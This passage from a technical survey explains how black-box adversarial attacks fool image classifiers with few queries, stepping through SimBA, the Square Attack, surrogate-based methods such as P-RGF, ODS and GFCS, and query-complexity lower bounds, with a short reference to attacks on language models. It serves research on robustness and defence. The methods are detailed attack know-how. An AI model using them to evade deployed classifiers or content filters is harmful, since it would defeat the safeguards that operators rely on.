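| Average queries, images that NES solved | 2,938 | 2,421 | 999 |

The time prior on its own slightly raises the usual average, but only because it halves the failure rate. On the images that NES solved, it uses 30% fewer queries. Under the maximum norm, both priors together reduce the number of queries by a factor of 1.6 by the usual average and 2.5 on the images that NES solved. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, NES averages about 3,570 queries and the bandit attack about 1,530, a factor of 2.3 fewer.

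The results were more mixed on other networks, where Ilyas and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on Inception v3. Under the maximum norm, the bandit attack cut the average number of queries from 1,397 with NES to 722 on ResNet-50, and from 764 to 370 on VGG16, and it failed less often on both. But under the Euclidean norm, it failed on 17.2% of images against VGG16, compared with 11.6% for NES, and on the images that NES had solved it needed almost as many queries (1,219, compared with 1,244 for NES). The priors are general properties of images and networks, but an attacker may still need to tune the attack to each target.

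Theory for attacks that use priors came later. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) analyses how fast these methods converge, including one that takes its prior from its own past estimates. The paper leaves non-convex functions, such as the loss of a neural network, to future work.

### Discrete logarithms and generic algorithms

Dividing the powers of 2 by 101 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 27, 54 and so on. The discrete logarithm of 27 is 7, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 27. Computing a power is easy even for numbers hundreds of digits long, but recovering the exponent is hard. The Diffie–Hellman method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a public line, depends on that difficulty.

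Shoup (1997), in *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems*, studied generic algorithms, which work in any group (a set with a suitable multiplication) because they treat its elements as meaningless labels. A generic algorithm can submit two labels and get the label of their product or quotient, and it can see when two labels are identical. It learns nothing else about the elements, so its access resembles that of a black-box attacker.

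Shoup proved that after m such operations, the probability of having found the logarithm is at most on the order of m²/p, where p is the largest prime factor of the group's size. A reliable generic algorithm therefore needs about √p operations. The proof uses the fact that everything the algorithm can compute has the form g^(a + bx), where x is the unknown logarithm and a and b are known. The algorithm gains information about x only when two different expressions of this form have the same label. There are about m²/2 pairs of expressions, and each pair coincides with probability at most 1/p. Known generic methods reach the bound, so it cannot be substantially improved in this model.

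In the integers modulo a prime, the labels are numbers that can be factored. Index calculus is a family of methods that use this fact. In the example above, 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 27, which is 3³, so three times the logarithm of 3 must equal 7. Exponents here repeat every 100 steps, so the logarithm of 3 is 69, because 3 × 69 = 207, which counts as 7. To find the logarithm of 17, one doubles 17 repeatedly until the remainder has only small factors. Eight doublings give 9, or 3². The logarithm of 17 plus 8 therefore equals 2 × 69 = 138, which counts as 38, so the logarithm of 17 is 30. A generic algorithm could not have taken either step, because it cannot factor the labels 27 and 9.

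In *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic*, Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel explain how the method works at full scale. It collects many such relations among a set of small primes, solves them together as a linear system, and then uses one more relation to connect the target number to those primes.

Index calculus is older than Shoup's theorem. Adleman (1979), in *A Subexponential Algorithm for the Discrete Logarithm Problem with Applications to Cryptography*, quotes Diffie and Hellman as assuming that the best algorithm then known, which takes about √q steps for a prime q, was close to optimal. They had suggested primes of about 200 bits. Adleman calculated that, at one operation per microsecond, the old algorithm would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years for such a prime and the new one would take 2.6 days. Shoup knew of this work and wrote that his bounds "have no bearing"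 on index calculus.

Later versions went further. Researchers describe the running times with the expression

L(α) = exp(c · (ln N)^α · (ln ln N)^(1−α))

where N is the size of the group. An α of 1 means exponential growth in the number of digits, as for generic algorithms, and an α of 0 means polynomial growth. Adleman's method has an α of 1/2, and the number field sieve, the best method for large primes, has 1/3. For fields built from a small prime, 1/3 stood as the record for nearly thirty years, until a series of results from 2013 onwards brought the exponent close to 0.

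In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) computed a discrete logarithm modulo a 795-bit prime with the number field sieve. The computation took 3,200 core-years, or about 2⁶⁸ processor cycles, whereas a generic algorithm would have needed about 2³⁹⁷ group operations. By comparison, image priors reduced the number of queries in the bandit attack by a factor of two or three.

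For many standard elliptic-curve groups, nobody has found an algorithm better than a generic one, so their keys can be smaller. Ordinary Diffie–Hellman needs a prime of about 3,072 bits for 128-bit security, while an elliptic curve needs a group size of only about 256 bits, as long as no one discovers a structure to exploit.

*The Structured Generic-Group Model*, by Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu, extends Shoup's approach to algorithms that may use some of a group's structure. In a group of prime order q, an algorithm that can exploit the structure of only a fraction δ of the elements needs at least about √q or 1/δ operations, whichever is smaller. This bound covers a broad class of index-calculus methods but not the number field sieve. They take a generic lower bound to mean that "any fast algorithm must be non-generic". The optimality of NES can be read the same way, to mean that a much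 better attack has to use knowledge from elsewhere, whether earlier steps, the nature of images or another model.

### How much one answer can reveal

A stronger result would limit every attack, whatever the attacker knows. The simplest limits of this kind come from counting information. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly consider an attacker who wants to find all n signs of the gradient. The attacker submits sign patterns and learns how many signs in each are wrong. Each answer is one of n + 1 numbers, so it carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits, while the n signs contain n bits. The attacker therefore needs at least n/log₂(n + 1) queries, which is about 14,900 for Inception v3. The bandit attack averages 1,117 queries on the images where it succeeds, which is possible because an attack needs only somewhat more than half of the signs to be right.

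Worst-case bounds from optimisation theory also apply to a harder task than the attacker's. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) proves that with two function values per step, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the dimension d. This bound is for the hardest convex function in a class and, like the results of Berahas and colleagues, it concerns getting close to a minimum, which an attack doesn't need to do.

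*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies evasion directly. The attacker is a spammer who sees only whether a filter blocks a message and wants to get past it with nearly the smallest possible change. The paper's bounds apply when the blocked messages form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. In the worst case, any method then needs at least as many queries as there are features, and at least as many as a binary search to the desired accuracy. If the spammer measures the change by adding up the changes to individual features, one method needs only modestly more queries than this minimum. With Euclidean distance, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features. These bounds are for a single input, as are the query counts in attack papers, so the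 two can be compared directly, although the regions that a neural network assigns to its classes are not generally convex and an image attacker accepts any change within the perturbation bound, even if a much smaller one would work.

### The entropy of decision boundaries

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the true label of every input and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample. The attacker makes q queries, each answered with one of two labels, and then must commit to a rule for changing every possible input. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack would. q is therefore the total number of queries for all inputs, not a count per image.

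Their general bound comes from counting outcomes. Different training samples produce different classifiers, and a given rule for changing inputs works against some of these and not others. Let s be the largest share of the possible classifiers that any one rule defeats. With q yes-or-no answers, an attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules, which between them defeat at most a share of 2^q · s. For the attack to succeed with probability 1 − κ, this share must be at least 1 − κ, so

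q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

The more the decision boundary varies from one training sample to another, the smaller s is and the more queries the attacker needs. Głuch and Urbanke call this variation the entropy of the boundary.

Because this bound is logarithmic, it is a much weaker guarantee than a key length. If no rule works against more than one in 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers, the bound is about 100 queries, whereas a brute-force search for a 100-bit key takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ trials. A cipher's strength comes from the computation needed to break it, which this bound does not measure. An attacker with unlimited computing power could identify an AES-128 key from only a couple of known plaintext blocks by testing every key against them.

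Głuch and Urbanke apply the result to two artificial tasks. In the first, the data lie on two parallel line segments, one per class, and the classifier gives each point the label of the nearest training example. To come within some fixed fraction of the white-box result, an attacker needs a number of queries that grows in proportion to the number of training examples. The classifier's errors depend on how the training points happen to fall in each stretch of the segments, so finding the errors in one stretch doesn't help the attacker find them in the next. A classifier that separates the same two segments with a straight line is far easier to attack, because two binary searches locate the line approximately, however many training examples were used.

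The second task is to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in d dimensions. The classifier is a small network whose units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The lower bound on queries is proportional to d, but the proof covers only a simplified version in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere. The claim that the real network is at least as hard to attack is a conjecture. About d² numbers describe an ellipsoid completely, so an attack with roughly d² queries should be possible. In 500 dimensions, the number of queries needed would then be between the order of 500 and the order of 250,000.

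### Whether any bound covers a deployed network

None of these results covers a trained image network of the kind that companies deploy, and no published bound appears to. The closest is another theorem by Głuch and Urbanke, which applies to any learning algorithm whose errors fall in unpredictable places:

q ≥ log₂(η / (3Cδ))

Here δ is the ordinary error rate, η is the error rate under the best white-box attack, and C measures how far the errors concentrate on particular inputs (1 if they don't). Earlier experiments on the spheres task produced a network with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ that a white-box attacker could fool half the time. For this network, the formula gives 64 queries if C = 1. A classifier with an error rate of 1% gets a guarantee of only about five queries for the whole distribution of inputs, even if every input is vulnerable.

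Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any existing two-class classifier and at most doubles its error rate. It guarantees that an attacker needs at least on the order of ε/(√d · ε′) queries, where ε is the distance between the classes, d the number of input dimensions and ε′ the size of the attacker's change. For images of the size Inception v3 uses, and ignoring constants, the defence would guarantee 100 queries only against changes about 50,000 times smaller than the distance between the classes.

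A much better bound for a particular network seems to require some restriction on what the attacker knows. Głuch and Urbanke point out that an attacker who knew the training data and a deterministic learning algorithm could rebuild the classifier and would need no queries. A lower bound therefore has to average over many networks that the attacker cannot tell apart before querying them. If those networks have similar weaknesses, a single rule defeats many of them, and if it works against half of them, the entropy bound drops to about one query.

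Other theoretical work gives defenders little more to rely on. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) shows that an attacker can reconstruct a network with one hidden layer from its outputs. It mentions that adding noise to the answers might give provable protection, and suggests that a service could one day use lower bounds to decide how many queries to allow each user. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that, for some simple classes of classifiers, an outside auditor cannot certify robustness with any finite number of queries alone.

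The most recent attempt at a general formula concerns language models. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) states that an attack with a failure probability of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the number of bits one answer reveals about the attacker's target. The formula cannot hold in general. If one answer reveals a yes-or-no secret exactly, I is 1 and one query is enough, but for ε = 0.001 the formula gives ten. The paper's measurements are more useful than its theorem. Across seven models, the number of queries that adaptive attacks needed fell roughly in inverse proportion to the estimated leak, from about a thousand when attackers saw only the answer text to about a hundred when they also saw the model's numerical scores.

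## Random search with structured patterns

The attacks described so far use queries to estimate a gradient and then follow the estimate. In 2019 several score-based attacks used random search instead. The attacker changes the image, submits it, and keeps the change only if the score moves in the right direction. Javeri and colleagues count random search and gradient estimation as the two common approaches. How well random search works depends mostly on which changes the attacker tries.

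### SimBA

SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, is probably the simplest version. The attacker fixes a set of directions at right angles to each other, such as the individual pixel values, and picks one at random. They add a step of 0.2 along it and keep the step if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise they try subtracting the step, and if that fails too, they pick another direction. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, because the first try often works.

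Smooth waves across the whole image make better search directions than single pixels. On a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, a step one way or the other lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of the low-frequency waves tested, but for only 73% of the single pixels. SimBA needed a median of 944 queries with pixels and 582 with waves. It also removed the top three Google Cloud Vision labels from about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 calls per image, which cost $7.50 at the time.

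SimBA never uses a direction twice, so the attacker can't take back a step that later turns out to be a poor one.

### Searching only the corners

Under a maximum-norm bound, each number in the image can move up or down by at most ε, so the allowed images form a box around the original. If the score behaves like a weighted sum, the best point in the box is a corner, where every number has moved by the full ε. Moon and colleagues ran a white-box attack to convergence on CIFAR-10 and found that most of its final changes were ±ε. An attacker therefore only needs to choose the sign of each change. For Inception v3 that still leaves 2 to the power 268,203 corners, so the attacker has to flip many signs at once.

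Moon and colleagues' Parsimonious attack starts by dividing each of the three colour channels into an 8 × 8 grid of blocks. The attacker measures the effect of flipping each block, flips the most helpful ones, flips back any that no longer help, then cuts every block into four and repeats. To save queries, the attacker uses old measurements as upper limits on how much a flip can help, which is valid if a flip becomes less useful as others accumulate. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample to this assumption, but the method works well anyway. It needed a median of 237 queries on Inception v3. It fooled the hardened CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier on 48.0% of images, slightly more than a 20-step white-box attack did (47.2%).

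SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, has an even simpler schedule. The attacker starts with random signs and flips all of them, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, keeping every flip that helps. If all slopes have the same size and the starting signs are right in the first half of the image and wrong in the second, SignHunter finds every sign in three queries. Flipping one sign at a time would take one query per number in the image, plus one.

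If the weighted-sum approximation holds, about two queries per number in the input are enough to match the one-step white-box attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. For Inception v3, that would be over half a million queries, but most attacks end long before reaching that total. Against a standard MNIST network, with a large bound of 0.3, SignHunter succeeded on every image with an average of 12 queries.

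### The Square Attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the corners and dropped the fixed grid. Their loss is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the image is adversarial once the margin is negative. The maximum-norm version of the attack works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, draw a random sign for each colour channel and move that channel's values up or down by ε.
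2. Place a square at a random position. For each colour channel, draw one sign and set the whole square to +ε or −ε relative to the original image.
3. Query the classifier. If the margin has fallen, keep the square. Otherwise restore what was there before.
4. Repeat with a new square until the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

The attack clips pixel values to the range between black and white. Later squares can overlap earlier ones, so the attacker can overwrite a bad choice, which SimBA doesn't allow.

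The first squares cover 5% of the image. Their area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, and four more times by query 8,000. On a 224 × 224 image, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 35, 25 and 18, and eventually to 3. Large squares make quick progress early on, and small ones refine the pattern. The starting size is the only setting, and it hardly needs tuning. The attack on ResNet-50 averaged fewer than 140 queries with starting sizes from 1.25% to 40% of the image.

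### Four queries by hand

In this example, a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels has a margin of 9. The table shows how much the margin rises when each pixel goes up by ε. The margin falls by the same amount when the pixel goes down by ε. The attacker can't see these numbers.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
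| Row 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker draws random stripes and then 2 × 2 squares:

| Query | Pattern | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes: down, up, up, down | 7 | Starting point |
| 2 | Bottom-left square down | 11 | Undone |
| 3 | Top-left square down | 1 | Kept |
| 4 | Bottom-right square down | −3 | Adversarial |

Most of the improvement comes from the third query. The four slopes in the top-left corner are all positive, so one sign suits all four pixels, whereas the stripes had cancelled out there. At the end, 13 of the 16 pixels have moved the right way. Measuring every slope first would have taken 17 queries. The draws in this example are lucky, but the main advantage is real because neighbouring slopes in photographs tend to have the same sign, which makes a patch of one sign a good guess. The bandit attack used the same regularity to improve its gradient estimates.

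### Why squares work

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify using squares by considering the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter of side s outputs a weighted sum of the s × s pixels under it. Altering all of these pixels instead of a few makes a large change in the output possible, even if the attacker doesn't know the weights. The best shape for a fixed number of altered pixels is therefore the one that contains the most complete s × s windows.

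Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the shape closest to one always contains the most complete filter windows. With 36 pixels and 3 × 3 filters, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle 10, and a 2 × 18 strip none. Scattered pixels usually contain none either.

The proof shows how much the first layer's output could change, but even a large change there may not alter the label. The change is also largest only when the signs of the perturbation under the filter match those of the filter's weights. A patch with one sign per colour often won't match, because many filters respond to edges and have both positive and negative weights. The proof therefore supports the choice of shape but doesn't justify the uniform sign.

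Changing a square of pixels together is justified because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. If all the slopes in a square of side h are equal, moving every pixel the same way has an effect proportional to h². If each pixel's sign is chosen independently at random, most of the effect cancels and the remainder is proportional to h. Using the same sign throughout a square of side 50 is therefore about 50 times as effective. Real slopes are less regular, so the actual gain is smaller.

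There is also a convergence proof, but only for a variant of the attack with independent signs for every pixel and no limit on the total change.

### What each ingredient contributes

The best evidence for these choices is an experiment in which Andriushchenko and colleagues changed them one at a time. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 images with a bound of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Every version below succeeded on every image, so their average query counts are directly comparable.

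| Changed pixels | Signs | Start | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | One per pixel and colour | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Random | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and colour | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The average number of queries falls by a factor of 5.5 from the first row to the last, mostly because the pixels are grouped. Uniform signs help little when the pixels are scattered (401 to 339) but halve the average when they form a square (153 to 73), as one would expect if the benefit comes from neighbouring pixels having similar slopes. The exact shape matters less, since rectangles of the same average area need only about a quarter more queries than squares.

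The stripes lower the average number of queries by only a fifth, from 91 to 73, but they more than halve the median. They evidently help most with images that are easy to attack, many of which need hardly any search. The average varies little with the random seed. Over ten runs, it was 72 with a standard deviation of 2.

### A median of one query

The main test covered three ImageNet networks. The median query counts were:

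| | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter, bound 0.05 | 95 | 39 | 43 |
| Square Attack, bound 0.05 | 24 | 11 | 1 |
| Square Attack, bound 4/255 | 391 | 213 | 115 |

The first query of the Square Attack sends the striped image, before any search. A median of 1 query on VGG-16 therefore means that random stripes alone fool the network on at least half of the images where the attack succeeds. At the bound of 0.05 the failure rate was 0.0%, so this is also about half of all the images VGG-16 had classified correctly. The attacker doesn't need scores or any other feedback for these images. The average was 31 queries because the remaining images do need a search.

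The count is this low as much because of the network and the bound as because of the attack. A change of 0.05 is visible. The last row of the table uses a bound about a third as large, which Andriushchenko and colleagues describe as imperceptible. With that bound, the median on VGG-16 rises from 1 query to 115, and the failure rate on Inception v3 rises from 0.3% to 5.4%.

Stripes are much less useful when the attacker wants one particular wrong class. Targeted attacks on Inception v3 at the bound of 0.05 succeeded on all 1,000 images, but took a median of 2,859 queries and an average of 4,584. For these attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with a loss that uses the scores of all the classes. They suspected that the margin works badly here because the strongest competing class keeps changing, so later squares tend to undo the effect of earlier ones.

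The Square Attack doesn't rely on gradients, so it can also expose defences that merely make gradients useless. One such defence averages the network's outputs over many points around the image. It kept 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet under a white-box gradient attack, but only 0.4% under the Square Attack. An attacker with full access who follows a misleading gradient can therefore do worse than one who only sees scores.

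### Euclidean bounds

A Euclidean bound makes the search harder because it limits the combined change to all the pixels, so changing one region more means changing another less. Andriushchenko and colleagues' Euclidean version picks two square windows at random and erases the existing change in one so that it can change the other more. The patch it adds there has two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges. The search starts from a 5 × 5 grid of such patches instead of stripes.

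This is the setting of the earlier comparison on Inception v3, where SimBA's wave version had a lower average query count than the Square Attack but failed on 35.5% of images. SimBA's design explains both results. Its steps are at right angles, so by Pythagoras T kept steps of length 0.2 add up to a change of length 0.2√T. A bound of 5 therefore allows 625 kept steps, which take very roughly 900 queries. After that the attacker can't add more steps or undo earlier ones to make room. Images that need a longer search count as failures and are left out of the average.

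The same pattern is weaker on ResNet-50, where SimBA averages 582 queries and fails on 12.7% of images, while the Square Attack averages 616 queries and fails on 0.7%. On the ResNet-50 images that SimBA, the Square Attack and the bandit attack all solved, the Square Attack averages 287 queries and SimBA 563. On VGG-16, the Square Attack averages fewer queries than SimBA (377 against 452) and fails less often (0.8% against 7.9%).

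Omitting failures from the average favors the Square Attack itself in the targeted Euclidean test on Inception v3, which used 200 images and a cap of 60,000 queries per image. Of the three attacks, it had the lowest average, 19,794 queries, but the highest failure rate, 33.5%. The bandit attack averaged 20,489 queries and failed on 24.5% of images. Counting each failure as 60,000 queries raises the averages to about 33,300 for the Square Attack and 30,200 for the bandit attack.

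### Budgets of 200 queries

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of rejected changes, which random search almost entirely discards. The attacker fits a statistical model to every result so far and uses it to predict a likely score and an uncertainty for each untried pattern. The attacker then queries the pattern with the largest expected improvement.

Bayesian optimization becomes impractical in high dimensions. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019), Shukla, Willmott and colleagues therefore searched for coarse patterns described by at most 972 numbers and enlarged them to full size. With a perturbation bound of 0.05 and a budget of 200 queries, they fooled ResNet-50 on 74.2% of images, Inception v3 on 81.6% and VGG-16 on 63.0%.

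The median was 6 queries on all three networks. The attack begins with five random patterns, so half the successes needed at most one pattern selected by the statistical model. As with the stripes, many images are misclassified under almost any coarse pattern, and the statistical model contributed little to those successes.

Shukla and colleagues report that their Bayesian method uses 80% fewer queries on average than the Parsimonious attack. On ResNet-50, it averaged 17 queries and the Parsimonious attack averaged 79, with similar success rates. These averages exclude failed attacks. If each failure counts as 200 queries, the averages rise to about 64 and 113, and the reduction falls to 43%. Above 1,000 queries, the Parsimonious and bandit attacks succeed more often than the Bayesian method. Andriushchenko and colleagues later found that even below 200 queries, the Square Attack's success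 rate was roughly 20 percentage points higher than the Bayesian method's on every network.

### Newer attacks without surrogates

The Square Attack is still a standard point of comparison. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, describes it as very powerful and says it needs a few dozen queries. Two recent attacks that also work without a surrogate model have improved on it in some settings, but not clearly on the ImageNet networks used in its original tests.

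*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces RIBA, an attack that does more computation between queries to make better use of each one. The attacker keeps an average and a spread for every number in the pattern and draws each new pattern from them. A very small neural network learns from past queries to predict how well a pattern will do. After each query, the attacker updates this network 40 times and the averages and spreads 120 times, using the network's predictions in place of the real classifier.

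Krone and colleagues ran both attacks on the same images, with a cap of 10,000 queries. Both succeeded on at least 99.2% of images in every case, so failures distort the averages only slightly.

| Target | Bound | Square Attack, average / median | RIBA, average / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 147 / 67 | 107 / 50 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 0.05 | 221 / 31 | 239 / 66 |
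| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.05 | 204 / 102 | 311 / 79 |

RIBA is clearly better on the CIFAR-10 network, which was also used to tune its settings. On Inception v3 it is slightly worse on average and takes twice as many queries at the median, although it does better on the hardest 5% of images (2,069 queries on average, against 2,779). The result is mixed on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which is a newer design that doesn't slide small filters over the image. The Square Attack's median there is more than three times its median on Inception v3, but its average is about the same. Krone and colleagues blame the higher median on the stripes, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had chosen for convolutional networks, while the squares still seem to work.

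*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces squares with superpixels, compact regions of similar colour that follow the contents of the picture. The attacker flips the sign of the perturbation in one region and one colour channel at a time, first with a few large regions and later with many small ones. Oe and colleagues tested the attack at a bound of 4/255 on 19 ImageNet networks, most of them trained to be harder to attack. After 1,000 iterations, its success rate averaged 2.1 percentage points above that of the best older attack on each network.

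They don't report average or median query counts, so this gain can't be converted into queries saved. Their success rates also include images that the network misclassified before the attack. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the Superpixel Attack reached 47.5% after 100 iterations, level with the Square Attack and behind SignHunter's 50.1%. After 1,000 iterations, it reached 87.3%, compared with 84.6% for the Square Attack. The extra 900 iterations raised its success rate by about 40 points on this network, but only from 26.9% to 30.6% on ConvNeXt-L, a large hardened network.

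## Preparing the attack on surrogate models

In the attacks described so far, the attacker learns about the target only by querying it. The bandit attack also uses some general knowledge of photographs, and the Square Attack some knowledge of convolutional networks, but neither attacker knows anything about the gradient at a particular image before the first query. An attacker with a surrogate model can compute the surrogate's gradient at any image without querying the target, and use it as a guess at the target's gradient. When the surrogate is good enough, a handful of queries per image can be enough to find an adversarial example.

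### Transfer

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which researchers call transfer. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) explains that networks trained on similar problems learn to respond to similar features, so they tend to be vulnerable to similar changes to the same image.

In the toy example, the cat picture had a total of 3, and moving all 10,000 pixels the right way lowered the total by 5. Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate classifier of the same kind, and its weights have the same sign as the target's for 85% of the pixels. Moving every pixel against the surrogate's signs lowers the target's total by (0.85 − 0.15) × 5 = 3.5, to −0.5, and the target no longer outputs "cat". If only 70% of the signs agree, the total falls by 2 and the attack fails, but the surrogate still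 gives the attacker a direction whose cosine similarity to the target's gradient is 0.4. Reaching the same similarity with random directions would take about 1,600 pairs of queries, since √(1,600/10,000) = 0.4.

An attacker who relies on transfer alone sends the target no queries while preparing the image, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the setting. The drawback, which *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses, is that nothing guarantees success on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many transfer methods under the same conditions. They altered 1,000 images using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with a maximum-norm bound of 16/255 (about 0.063), and counted how many of them other networks misclassified:

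| Method | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient's signs | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten small steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| GRA, a later method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

Taking ten small steps instead of one doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowers it on the other three networks, probably because the extra steps exploit quirks that only ResNet-50 has. Newer methods transfer much more reliably, but GRA still fails on more than half of the images against the vision transformer ViT.

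### Correcting the surrogate with queries

Queries can tell the attacker where the surrogate is wrong. P-RGF, by Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, estimates the gradient from random directions, much as NES does, but tilts each direction towards the surrogate's gradient:

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

Here v is the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and r is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker relies on the surrogate.

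The best λ depends on the cosine similarity α between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, which the attacker has to estimate. A query a short way along v gives the target's slope along v, and slopes along a few random directions give the approximate length of the target's gradient. Dividing the slope along v by this length gives α. Cheng and colleagues save queries by measuring the length only occasionally, because it changes slowly.

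They prove that the attacker should set λ to 1, and so use the surrogate's gradient unchanged, whenever

α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2)

where q is the number of random directions the attacker could afford to measure and d is the number of dimensions. For Inception v3 and 50 directions, the threshold for α is only about 0.02. A surrogate's gradient can be nearly at right angles to the target's and still be a better guess than 50 measurements would provide, because random measurements reveal so little in 268,203 dimensions.

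*Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) uses the surrogate to choose the random directions. Random noise in the pixels barely changes a network's scores, so the attacker learns little from most noisy queries. The paper's method, output diversified sampling (ODS), gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1, then takes the gradient of the weighted sum of the surrogate's class scores. A step along this gradient changes the surrogate's scores a lot, and usually the target's too. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, the target's outputs for different ODS samples lay about ten times as far apart as for Gaussian noise, but an untrained surrogate gave no such benefit.

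Tashiro and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with ResNet-34 as the only surrogate, on 300 images and with a Euclidean bound of about 12.3. An estimator using plain random directions averaged 633 queries, and the same estimator with ODS directions averaged 133. P-RGF averaged 211. All three attacks succeeded on every image, so the averages are comparable. However, Lord and colleagues later found that much of the difference between P-RGF and the ODS attack came from their default settings. When they gave P-RGF the ODS attack's settings, its median against ResNet-50 dropped from 62 queries to 16, below the ODS attack's 33.

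Attacks that use surrogate models don't always need fewer queries than a good search without them. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a maximum-norm bound of 0.05, the ODS attack with four surrogates averaged 78 queries, while the Square Attack, which uses none, averaged 60. Both succeeded on every image. Under a Euclidean bound of 5, the ODS attack averaged 144 queries and the Square Attack 647. The surrogates helped most with targeted attacks under that bound, where the ODS attack averaged 1,285 queries and the Square Attack 11,647, and the ODS attack succeeded slightly more often.

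### GFCS

Lord and colleagues thought that these attacks trusted the surrogate too little. Their own attack, GFCS ("Gradient First, Coimage Second"), is a version of SimBA that takes its directions from surrogates:

1. Pick a surrogate and compute the gradient of its margin between the target's current top class and the runner-up.
2. Move the image a fixed distance along this gradient, return it to the allowed region if necessary, and query the target. If the target's own margin has not improved, try the opposite direction.
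3. Keep a step that helps and go back to step 1. If neither direction helps, try the other surrogates, if there are any.
4. When every surrogate's gradient has failed at the current image, try random ODS directions until one helps, then return to step 1.

The coimage in the name is the set of directions in which a small step changes the surrogate's scores. Inception v3 takes 268,203 numbers as input but returns 1,000 class scores. The gradients of those scores therefore span at most 1,000 dimensions, and a small step at right angles to every gradient leaves the scores practically unchanged. The fallback in step 4 searches only these 1,000 dimensions, and step 1 searches one.

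A random direction in n dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√n with a fixed gradient, or 0.002 for n = 268,203 and 0.03 for n = 1,000. If the target's gradient lay entirely within the surrogate's coimage, a random ODS direction would therefore be about 16 times as useful as random noise. The real gain is smaller because the two networks respond to somewhat different features.

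Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 images per network, with a cap of 10,000 queries and ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. They also tested a version without the fallback, which uses only the surrogate's loss gradient, and repeated that test with four surrogates (VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2):

| Target | GFCS, median queries | GFCS, success | No fallback, one surrogate | No fallback, four surrogates |
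|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% | 96.50% |
| Inception v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% | 80.20% |

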